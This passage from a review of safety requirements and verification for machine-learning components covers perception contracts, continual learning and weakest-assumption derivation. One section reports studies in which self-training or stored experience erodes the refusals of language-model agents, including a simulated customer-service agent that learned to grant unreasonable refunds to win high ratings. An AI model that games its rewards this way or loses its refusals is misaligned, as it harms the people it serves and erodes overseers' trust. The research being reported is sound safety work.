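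Partial specifications are still worth writing, because each one clearly defines some failures that were vague before. In their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) also consider them a viable path, but find it hard to say how much partial specification is enough. Other researchers have tried to get the missing conditions from sources other than a written definition.

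### Human sight as the yardstick

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the requirement on human recognition. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognize what it shows, it should not affect the component's either. Local robustness requires someone to pick the size of the allowed change, whereas this approach determines it by experiment.

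They start with a realistic change, such as frost on the image, and measure how much it degrades what people see:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. The researchers set Δ to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. They showed original and altered photographs to about 2,000 people online, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked whether the picture contained a car. For the main dataset, they collected 80,000 answers covering eight kinds of change. They sorted the altered images by Δ and looked for the point where human performance fell significantly. For frost, people stayed as accurate as on the original images up to Δ = 0.84, and their answers stayed the same as for the originals up to Δ = 0.91.

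These thresholds give two requirements that a program can test. Up to 0.84, the component's accuracy on frosted images must be at least as high as on the originals. Up to 0.91, its answers must stay the same as often as they do under barely noticeable frost. The second requirement needs no labels on the test images, so it avoids the annotators' disagreements.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many fell only slightly short. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 99.57% on the original images and 99.07% on the frosted ones.

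The requirements compare a component's performance before and after an image changes, so they don't ensure that it is accurate to begin with. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a classifier passes because it is right about one image in three both before and after a change in brightness. Somebody still has to set the required accuracy on clear images, and the labels still define what counts as the object. The thresholds are also specific to one kind of image. The accuracy threshold for frost was 0.84 on the first dataset but 0.61 on a second dataset of much smaller images. A carmaker that switched to a camera with a different resolution might therefore need a new experiment.

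The 2022 experiments used only yes-or-no questions about cars in still pictures. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) had demonstrated an earlier version of the approach on an object detector, which also has to locate what it finds. For the braking camera, the approach could justify a rule that the detector must tolerate any frost that would not impair a driver's perception. It sets no requirement for a night scene in which people see nothing, even if a better sensor could detect something.

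### Input conditions learned by a second classifier

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the missing definition with another learned component. It studies an Audi network that turns camera images directly into the next point and direction for the car to follow. A sensible property is that the network's output never points far to the left when the road bends to the right. The condition on the output is a simple inequality, but "the road bends to the right", like "pedestrian", has no precise definition in terms of the image.

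Their method has four steps:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. A training program fits a small classifier h to these labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons (the network's nodes) in a layer close to the output, not the pixels.
3. The researchers run the training images through the network and record the range S of values that those neurons take.
4. A verifier searches S for neuron values n such that h(n) = "bends right" and the remaining layers turn n into "far left".

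The verifier analyses only the last few layers, so the search is feasible even though the whole network is very large. If the search finds nothing, the property holds, assuming that h is always right and that the neuron values on the road stay within S. A runtime monitor can check the second assumption while the car drives.

Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved on these terms that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. The added classifier did little better than chance at detecting another condition, traffic in adjacent lanes. They explain that a network trained to output a path tends to lose unrelated information before its last layers, and a classifier cannot recover that information once it is lost.

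The proof depends heavily on the assumption that h is always correct. Let γ be the probability that the road bends right and h fails to detect it. The proof does not cover those images, so Cheng and colleagues weaken the guarantee to one that holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on any training images that h gets wrong. Someone must then estimate γ from labelled samples, which brings back the questions about labels and coverage.

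A bend in the road is also an easier concept than a person. To verify "if a pedestrian is present, report one" in this way, engineers would have to train a second pedestrian detector on the first one's internal values. If those values contain no information about a half-hidden child, both detectors miss her and the proof still succeeds.

### Patterns of active neurons

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues propose learning the missing specification with a separate algorithm. They regard local robustness as a crude specification because it is tied too closely to single examples, and they look for a broader one inside the network.

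A ReLU neuron is either active (1) or inactive (0) for a given input. Images of the same class often activate many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ widely. A neural activation pattern lists the required state of each neuron, with * where either state will do. In a network with four neurons, the pattern ⟨1, 0, *, *⟩ covers every input that activates the first neuron and not the second. The specification is then

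for every input x: if x matches the pattern, then class(x) = c

and a verifier can try to prove it. To widen the pattern, Geng and colleagues change one entry at a time to * and keep the change if the proof still succeeds.

They illustrate the gain on ACAS Xu, using the region of inputs for which "weak left" is the right advice in a head-on encounter:

| Specification | Share of the region covered |
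|---|---|
| Local robustness around three reference points | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.6% |
| One pattern common to the three points | 10.6% |
| One pattern common to the whole region | 26.4% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary entries changed to * | 32.4% |

The best pattern covers almost eight times as much as local robustness, but still leaves out two thirds of the region. Researchers know that share only because ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for them to map the region. Nobody can map the set of all pedestrian images to measure how much of it a pattern covers. Geng and colleagues could estimate which neurons matter in VGG-19, an image classifier, but the network was too large for the available tools to verify the resulting patterns.

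Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern of neuron activations covering all the data of a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. The definition of "pedestrian" would then come from the network under test. If the network processes people in wheelchairs as street furniture, their images will not match the pattern, and the proof will succeed without covering them. A person still has to decide that people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians and check whether the pattern includes them. The pattern also refers to individual neurons, and retraining can change what activates them, so engineers would have to learn and check the pattern again for each new version of the network.

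## What does continued learning do to a specification?

Even a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs, and no individual neurons, can stop applying to a component in service. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, attach a time t to each part of the usual property:

fᵗ(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t)

Here fᵗ is the network in use at time t, and ⊆ means "lies within". A proof completed in January covers January's network, inputs and required outputs, and by July any of these may have changed.

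### Four kinds of change

The required outputs can change because the facts have changed or because people want something different. Counting these separately gives four kinds of change, and each invalidates a different part of a verification result:

| What changes | Example for the braking camera | What it invalidates |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | The company retrains the detector on new images | The model: the proof concerns a network that is no longer in the car |
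| The inputs met in service | The owner moves to a region with heavy snow | The assumption: the camera records images outside the set that the proof covers |
| The right answer to a given input | A garage refits the camera at a slightly different angle | The property: it demands an output that is now wrong |
| What people require | The authorities want cars to brake for e-scooter riders too | The purpose: the proof still holds, but people now want more than it proves |

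The refitted camera is the least obvious case. Suppose the camera sits 1.3 metres above the road and points straight ahead, and the component estimates distance from how low a pedestrian's feet appear in the image. A pedestrian whose feet appear 3.7 degrees below the centre is 20 metres away. If the camera points half a degree lower after a windscreen replacement, the same image comes from a pedestrian 17.6 metres away. A component that still reports 20 metres is wrong by more than two metres, although its contract allows only half a metre. Its parameters have not changed, and the proof covered this ordinary image.

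How often an input occurs can also change. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. Its developers accept this accuracy because they assume the system meets the object once every 10 hours. With one classification per encounter, that means an error about every 77 hours. If the system starts meeting the object every hour, the same model with the same accuracy makes an error about every 8 hours.

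*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap". When people's requirements change, such as when they make a new demand about e-scooters, the gap widens even if the car and the street stay the same, and someone then has to decide whether to rewrite the requirement.

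Only the change of parameters is learning. The other three changes also happen to frozen models and are often the reason for retraining, so several changes tend to happen together. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes the usual sequence for driving. Engineers discover unusual images during operation, add them to the set of inputs that the component must handle, and then adjust the network's parameters to handle them. The old proof covered network f on input set D, so the company now needs a proof for the adjusted network f′ on D together with the new inputs.

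### A two-weight example

A very small component shows what happens to a proof when the parameters change. It computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the property requires f to be at most 1. With weights (0.5, 0.4), f is largest when both inputs are 1, where it equals 0.9. The property holds.

Suppose the company then collects a new measurement, which gives 1.1 as the right answer at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The model's error there is 0.2. Because the two inputs are equal, a standard training program raises both weights by the same amount until the error disappears, which gives (0.6, 0.5). The new model fits the measurement exactly, but its maximum is 1.1, so it violates the property.

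The old proof used the sum 0.5 + 0.4, so it does not cover the new weights. It would not cover a harmless update either. With weights (0.55, 0.4), the maximum is 0.95 and the property still holds, but showing this requires a new sum. The check is easy for this component because the maximum is always |w₁| + |w₂|. A training program that kept this sum at or below 1 would preserve the property through every update. For real networks, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a complete check after each update takes a lot of computation, and proposes reusing parts of the old proof to save time. It adds that developers still rely mainly on accuracy over a test set. In the example here, the harmful update would have scored better for accuracy on the new measurement.

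If the measurement is right and the answer should be 1.1, the property's limit of 1 may be out of date. But if the limit protects something, such as a tyre that cannot take more braking force, the component should stay below it, even though this leaves an error. The training program cannot distinguish these cases because its data does not include the limit.

Changed inputs can cause a violation without any update. With the original weights, f reaches 1.08 if both inputs rise to 1.2. The proof is still correct, but it covers only inputs of at most 1.

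### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The two-weight component shows how this happens. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the original model gives 0.5 and the updated one gives 0.6, although the new measurement was for a different input. If 0.5 was correct, the update has introduced an error. Weights of (0.5, 0.6) would have fitted the new measurement and kept the old answer, but nothing in the training favored them because it used only the new measurement. Large networks forget in much the same way, since many different answers depend on the same parameters.

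*Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes an object detector trained on simulated street scenes. Its score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. After training on daytime images, the detector scored 36.23 by day. Further training on night images brought it to 35.29 at night, but its daytime score fell to 28.76. A detector trained on both sets together scored 36.41 by day and 34.24 at night, so the network had enough capacity to learn both.

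The losses can differ greatly between conditions. In the same work, a network that labels each pixel of a street scene was trained first on clear daytime images and then on night, fog, rain and overcast images. By the end, its daytime score was about 9 points below that of a network trained only for daytime, and its night score was about 48 points below that of a night-only network (29.48 against 77.77). A company that retested only in daylight would have missed most of the damage. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each condition, as Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for test data.

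Larger pretrained models have the same problem. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) identifies catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models, which process images and text together, after developers adapt them for use in driving systems.

### Training data shaped by the component itself

A deployed component can influence the data that later trains it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and gives the example of a lender whose future data includes only the loans that an earlier model led it to approve. The lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that training only on accepted applicants can therefore optimise the model for the wrong population.

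This could happen to the braking camera in several ways. If cars upload an image only when the detector reports a person, the annotators never see the pedestrians it misses. If the company saves money by letting the detector label its own training images, the pedestrians it misses are labeled as empty road. A detector that finds 90% of pedestrians at dusk would mislabel 100 out of every 1,000, and retraining would reward the next version for missing them too. A test set built the same way would count those misses as correct answers, so the measured score could rise while the detector got worse.

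*KROMA* (Tian, Nayan and colleagues, 2026) reports part of this problem on recordings of real drives. In preliminary experiments, detectors learned from labels that the original model generated. When driving conditions differed greatly from those in the original training data, the labels were poor and the updates could make performance worse.

When the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the recording does not show whether a collision would have happened without braking, so it is hard to label the braking as necessary or needless. Pedestrians might also step out more readily once they expect cars to stop, which would change how often the system encounters the situation it was built for.

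### Assurance for systems that learn in service

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built and tested a set of safeguards around a component that keeps learning. They work at a US Navy aviation centre and want to automate deck tracking on aircraft carriers, but they ran their experiments on small images of digits, which they rotated to imitate drift.

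Their framework contains several small image classifiers and a manager program that weighs their answers. Other networks compress and rebuild each incoming image, and a poor reconstruction indicates that the image differs from the training data. A runtime monitor checks confidence measures against stated requirements and uses a stored test set to look for forgetting. When performance seems to fall, the framework can retrain a classifier, but the new parameters replace the reserve parameters only if they meet the performance standards. The operator can also require human approval.

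A classifier trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees correctly identified every test image rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The researchers then tested adaptation in two sets of trials, starting from classifiers trained on rotations of up to 20 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference in the trials with "quickly changing" data, but it kept the system useful well beyond its original range in those with "slowly changing" data. In the slowly changing trials, the monitor also raised an alarm for the versions that did not adapt or adapted too little.

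These results are encouraging, but each set of trials ran only three times. The quick trials changed the angle by 10 degrees per step and the slow ones by 5 to 20, so speed alone may not explain the difference. Goodman and colleagues also note that nobody can directly measure accuracy on live data because it arrives without labels, so their monitor checks confidence instead. Confidence was correlated with accuracy in these trials, but a network can be confidently wrong, so requiring confidence is weaker than requiring accuracy. They left testing the parts that would predict failures and certify the system to future work.

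Newer work has moved to much more realistic data. Tian and colleagues used recordings from a car with a camera, a laser scanner and radar. They trained a detector on one drive, through a city at night in normal weather, then let different methods adapt it to nine other drives, including heavy snow and mountain fog. A detection counted only if the predicted three-dimensional box matched the true one closely enough, with an overlap of at least half their combined volume. The average precision of the frozen detector and three of the adaptive methods was:

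| Method | Original conditions | Nine new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | 50.30 | 15.57 |
| CTAOD | 11.22 | 25.14 |
| BECoTTA | 50.85 | 22.17 |
| KROMA | 50.30 | 48.44 |

CTAOD improved in the new conditions but lost most of its ability in the original ones. Its results also varied a lot with the order of the conditions. Over five random orders, the standard deviation was about 12 points in the original conditions and 15 in the new ones. Two cars could therefore start with the same detector, encounter the same conditions in a different order, and end up with detectors that perform very differently.

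KROMA avoids most of the forgetting by freezing the shared parameters and storing a separate set of adjustments for each combination of weather, road type and light. When a condition returns, KROMA loads the matching set. In a test where each new condition occurred three times, KROMA lost nothing between occurrences, while CTAOD lost an average of 11.6 points before the second occurrence and 17.5 before the third.

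KROMA had a high average score, but in a daytime alley it scored lowest of the eight adaptive methods, so a specification with a minimum for each condition might reject it. Every method in the comparison learned from images with correct labels, which a car in service would not have.

None of these scores measures safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update". It finds little direct evidence that anyone can automatically re-certify such systems as they change.

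### Loss of safety behaviour in self-improving agents

Learning can also erode behaviour that developers added for safety. Researchers have measured this in language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some of these agents train on tasks they set themselves, while others keep the model fixed and store notes from earlier tasks.

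Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both approaches. In one experiment, two coding models each invented programming problems, solved them, and received rewards based on whether the solutions worked. The smaller model refused about 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before this self-training and only one afterwards. In another experiment, a much larger model kept its parameters but received strategies it had distilled from earlier software tasks.

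Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a test closer to robotics. Their agents collected experience from harmless tasks in a simulated household, then received dangerous instructions. The table gives results from both groups:

| Model and form of learning | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, self-training | Refuses malicious code requests | 31.3% | 0.6% |
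| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, self-training | Refuses malicious code requests | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, stored strategies | Refuses malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o, stored household experience | Carries out harmful instructions | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, stored household experience | Carries out harmful instructions | 30.1% | 39.0% |

All seven models in the household test became less safe. To check whether longer prompts caused this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then carried out 26.8% of the harmful instructions, compared with 36.8% when it used experience gathered during the test. The researchers think the models became less safe because records of completed tasks show an agent how to act but give it no examples of when to refuse.

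Repairs only partly restored safety. Shao and colleagues told the 480B model to treat its stored strategies as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An agent can also become unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, one agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

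*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in more recent models, but it searched for tests that the learning agent failed and its non-learning twin passed. Its results therefore show that such failures exist but don't measure how common they are.

The percentages do not apply to a braking camera, which receives no instructions it could refuse and has no written notes to consult. The self-training result is more relevant, because the rewards counted only working code and did nothing to preserve the model's refusals. If a carmaker retrained a detector to reduce complaints about needless braking, and measured only false alarms, the detector could likewise become worse at finding children without affecting the false-alarm rate. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the forgetting experiments with driving data support it better than the agent studies do.

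The household results are more directly relevant to robots that take instructions, although they come from a simulator. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) found no benchmark designed for humanoid robots that improve themselves after deployment. It points out that these robots also change as their joints and sensors wear out, and that a bad update can become a physical hazard.

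### The risk of staying frozen

A company can avoid forgetting and training feedback by freezing the parameters, but the other three kinds of change continue. Nguyen and colleagues list new environments, users and tasks among the reasons the performance of a robot with frozen parameters can decline.

In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the frozen detector kept less than a third of its original score in new conditions. It had trained on a single drive, so a commercial detector with broader training would probably lose less. Broad training is hard to achieve, though. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that clear daytime scenes dominate the large datasets commonly used to train driving detectors.

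Picardi and colleagues describe restricting the operating conditions as a way to respond without retraining. If the camera performs poorly in fog, the company can exclude fog from the contract and turn automatic braking off when fog appears. The safety argument then stays valid for the remaining conditions, but the driver loses automatic braking when visibility is poor.

Rejecting updates can also block improvements. In experiments with software agents, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that safeguards reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Deciding whether to accept an update was hardest after a rule had changed, when rejecting it could preserve an obsolete rule and accepting it could damage abilities the agent still needed.

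## Can requirements for the component be derived from the safety of the whole system?

A company that must accept or reject an update needs a requirement that does not come from the detector or its training data. Engineers can derive one from the safety of the whole car. For example, the rule "stay at least one metre from every pedestrian while moving" concerns positions and speeds, which engineers can measure and put into a formula. They can then work backwards through the brakes and the control program, and ask which detector outputs would keep the car safe.

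The goal is to find the weakest condition that ensures safety, which is the one that excludes every unsafe detector and no safe one. This condition specifies what the detector must report when a person is actually standing 30 metres ahead, without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. On a test track, anyone can check that distance with a tape measure.

### From stopping distance to missed frames

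Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. It starts braking 0.5 seconds after a detection and then slows by 6 m/s every second. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

A stationary pedestrian first becomes visible in a frame taken at 50 metres. At 10 frames a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between frames, so it is 27.5 metres from the pedestrian by the sixteenth frame. If the first detection comes in that frame, the car stops 1.25 metres short of the pedestrian, which satisfies the one-metre rule. If it comes in the seventeenth, at 26 metres, the car is still moving at about 1.7 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian.

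The detector must therefore report the pedestrian at least once in the first 16 frames. If a detector misses pedestrians in 30% of frames, and the misses are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely, the probability of missing all 16 is 0.3¹⁶, or about 4 in a billion.

But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge is likely to miss them again a tenth of a second later. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector reports a given pedestrian in every frame or in none, and the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 16 frames is 30%.

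Even a slight correlation between misses can account for most collisions. A detector might miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, and miss the others independently in 29.3% of frames. Its average miss rate is still 30%, but the car hits about one pedestrian in a hundred. The requirement must therefore limit runs of consecutive misses as well as the average miss rate, and testing it requires video of the car's whole approach to a pedestrian instead of single photographs.

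The requirement also depends on the car's control program and speed. To reduce needless braking, an engineer might make the control program wait for two detections in a row. If misses are independent, this raises the probability of braking too late from 4 in a billion to about 9 in 10,000. With the original control program at 20 m/s, only the first three frames leave enough room to stop a metre short, and the detector misses all three with probability 2.7%.

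### Weakest assumptions for a taxiing aircraft

This calculation is short because the pedestrian stands still and the car only brakes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated the backward step for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

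Let M be the controller together with the plane's motion, and N any combination of camera and network. The weakest assumption A is the condition for which

N ⊨ A exactly when M ∥ N ⊨ φ

so every N that satisfies A keeps the plane safe, and every N that violates A can let it break a limit. A program finds A in four steps:

1. It checks M with perfect estimates, to find any errors in the controller itself. Here there were none.
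2. It lets the estimates take any value at all, and marks every state in which the plane breaks a limit.
3. It works backwards and also marks every state from which the plane will break a limit whatever the network reports next.
4. It removes the estimates that lead to a marked state. The sequences that remain make up A.

Bak and Tran's search for ACAS Xu also worked backwards from failures, but it needed the finished networks. Here, A is derived without the network, so it does not depend on the network's parameters or training data.

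The simplest version divides position and heading into three ranges each. If the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it must turn left at once. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and the requirement accepts all three, although two are wrong.

This tolerance makes a large difference. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure how often TaxiNet confuses the ranges, and built a probabilistic model that treats position and heading errors as independent. Their figures imply that in this situation the estimate is right about 31% of the time and acceptable about 74% of the time. The other 26% of estimates would take the plane past a limit at the model's next step, so this version of TaxiNet does not meet the requirement. The project's industry partner has started using such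 conditions to work out requirements for its networks.

The method scaled well to finer divisions. With nine possible estimates, the model of M had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and a MacBook Air computed the assumption in 81.5 seconds. The models are still simplified, with the plane moving from one range to the next in fixed steps, and the guarantee applies to the real plane only to the extent that the model describes it accurately.

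In service, the plane's true position is unavailable, so TaxiNet has to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a second, stricter assumption that mentions only the sequence of estimates, and used it as a runtime monitor that aborts when the sequence breaks the assumption. In their model, the monitored plane never broke a limit, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey got longer. It did so more slowly when the network was more accurate. A plane on a taxiway can usually stop, but stopping is a much worse fallback for a car on a motorway.

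### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed a related idea, the perception contract. It specifies, for each true state of the vehicle, which estimates the perception component may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state it as two conditions. Let x be the true state, e the surrounding conditions, such as fog, and h(x, e) the resulting estimate. The controller g turns an estimate into a command, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if its perception is perfect. A contract M(x) lists the acceptable estimates in state x, and must satisfy:

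- conformance: for every x in R and every e in the operating conditions, h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
- correctness: for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) ∈ R

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R is still in R after one step, and so after any number of steps. For the braking car, R could contain the states in which the car can still stop a metre short of the pedestrian. M(x) can include "no pedestrian" at 45 metres, because the car can still stop in time if a later frame detects the pedestrian, but not at 27.5 metres with the car still doing 15 m/s.

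Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that engineers can prove only one of these conditions, correctness. It concerns positions, speeds and a control program, which existing verifiers can handle. Engineers have to test conformance because it concerns camera images, which brings back the grounding problem.

They also doubt that people can write good contracts by hand, since that would mean predicting a network's errors in every situation. Their program learns contracts instead. For a small electric vehicle that follows a lane, they simulated 24,144 images and ran LaneNet, a lane-detection network, on each. They divided the results into 40 regions by the vehicle's position and heading. In each region, a learning program generated a contract that included all the estimates that led to safe steering. A solver then searched for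 an estimate that the contract allowed but that would take the vehicle out of R, and the learning program used any counterexample to revise the contract. When the solver could find only false counterexamples, they accepted the contract without a full proof.

The choice of R affected the results considerably. At first, R required the vehicle to keep getting closer to the centre line and better aligned with it. Even with excellent perception, a vehicle near the centre breaks this rule, because a tiny error puts the line on the wrong side. With the rule relaxed there, every training image led to safe steering in 30 regions, up from 22. The program then found contracts for all 40 regions at speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s. In the other ten regions, some training images led to unsafe steering, and the contracts cover only the safe images, so LaneNet already breaks them.

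Astorga and colleagues then checked contracts on 800 new simulated drives. With the relaxed rule, the more detailed type of contract correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates 99.89% of the time in the safe regions and 88.57% in the unsafe ones. A contract can also reveal errors that cause no harm during a drive. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes where there were three. The mistake was harmless at low speed but would have been dangerous at a higher one, and the contract rejected it at both speeds.

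Miao and colleagues use contracts to correct perception while the car drives. They reverse M, so that each estimate gives a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They tested this on simulated cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe:

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
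|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| YOLO and LaneNet | 9 |
| YOLO and LaneNet with correction | 42 |

The corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car did not stay safe merely by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to poor conformance, meaning that the true state sometimes lay outside the set of possible states they had learned from data. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. This figure is also an average, so it does not show whether the exceptions occur singly or in runs.

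Contracts can also show where a system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and found that low sun could make the vision-based control unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to stability, meaning that the vehicle settles onto its intended path, and found the conditions in which a landing system remains stable. A carmaker could use the same reasoning to decide how thick fog must be before the detector's contract excludes it.

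### Combining proofs and tests in ScenicProver

A complete safety argument must also cover brakes and sensors that sometimes fail. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that attaches a contract to each component and calculates a probability for the whole system. The evidence for a contract can be a computer-checked proof, a series of simulations or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee.

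If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, then

P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

If one holds 99% of the time and the other 98%, both hold at least 97% of the time. This bound is valid however strongly the failures are correlated, unlike the figure of 4 in a billion. Each probability also comes with a confidence level, because a finite number of tests can give a misleading estimate. The tool multiplies these confidence levels, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

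Vin and colleagues' main example is emergency braking for a vehicle ahead. The car has radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings. They assumed that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. They proved that when both are accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera's reading. They therefore didn't need to simulate those situations and could use all their tests on the others. They also proved that the control program brakes fully when the measured distance is too short, and assumed that full braking slows the car by the stated amount at least 99% of the time.

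The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. After eight hours of simulation, the guaranteed probabilities of safe operation were:

| System | Situations that needed no testing | Using contracts | Testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% |

For the braking car, 15 minutes of testing with contracts gave a better bound than eight hours without them. The car's proofs took a long time to write by hand, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them. Writing proofs may therefore soon be a much smaller obstacle than finding the right contracts.

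In ScenicProver, Vin and colleagues wrote the component contracts themselves and then proved that together they imply the requirement for the car. They leave deriving contracts from that requirement to future work. Their simulated camera also contains no learned component. It outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, and such errors are far easier to tolerate than those of a network that misses the same dark coat in 16 successive frames. The bounds apply to the simulated system, and simulation can miss real problems. In the debris-removal project that Farrell and colleagues describe, requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation showed gaps on the physical robot.

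### Rechecking only the component that changed

These methods all split the safety argument into two parts. The first shows that the rest of the system is safe with any component that satisfies the contract. The second shows that the current component satisfies it. Retraining the detector affects only the second part, so the company can keep its analysis of the brakes and control program, test the new detector on recorded approaches, and look for 16 consecutive misses. Vin and colleagues note that if the company had only tested the car as a whole, any change would invalidate all the earlier results.

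How useful a contract is after retraining depends on how it was derived. The weakest assumption covers every acceptable network, so a retrained network that violates it makes the system unsafe, at least in the model. A contract learned from the old network's errors is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it may exclude a retrained network whose errors are different but harmless. The company would then have to learn a new contract before it could accept the update.

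Other changes to the car can invalidate the contract. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, and a control program that waits for two detections needs more from the detector. ScenicProver calculates probabilities over whole journeys, so these need extra care. If a new detector makes the car brake later and harder, the brakes must work in difficult situations more often, and an old test of their reliability may no longer apply. Proofs that hold for every journey do not have this problem.

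*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping contracts under version control and updating them as the model, the training data and the operating conditions change. It also recommends that the perception component output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not rely on a guess.

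### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These three parts correspond to the environment model E, the property φ and the verifier in ordinary formal verification, but the paper covers a much wider range of systems. The world model should include every possible future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

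One objection is that nobody can specify harm that broadly. For the braking car, φ fits on one line because the harm is a collision. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company can do harm in ways that nobody has listed, and whether an outcome counts as harm often depends on what the people affected want. If the specification omits one kind of harm, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is correct. Working backwards from the safety of the whole system does not help, because the derivation would have to start from the missing definition of harm.

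The proposal partly answers this objection. Its world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require. It also allows several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so designers need not commit to a single definition of harm. This answer works well for a system with a narrow job, such as steering a plane along a taxiway. But the guarantee covers only the situations the model covers, so the objection still holds for a general-purpose assistant, whose users keep finding new uses for it.

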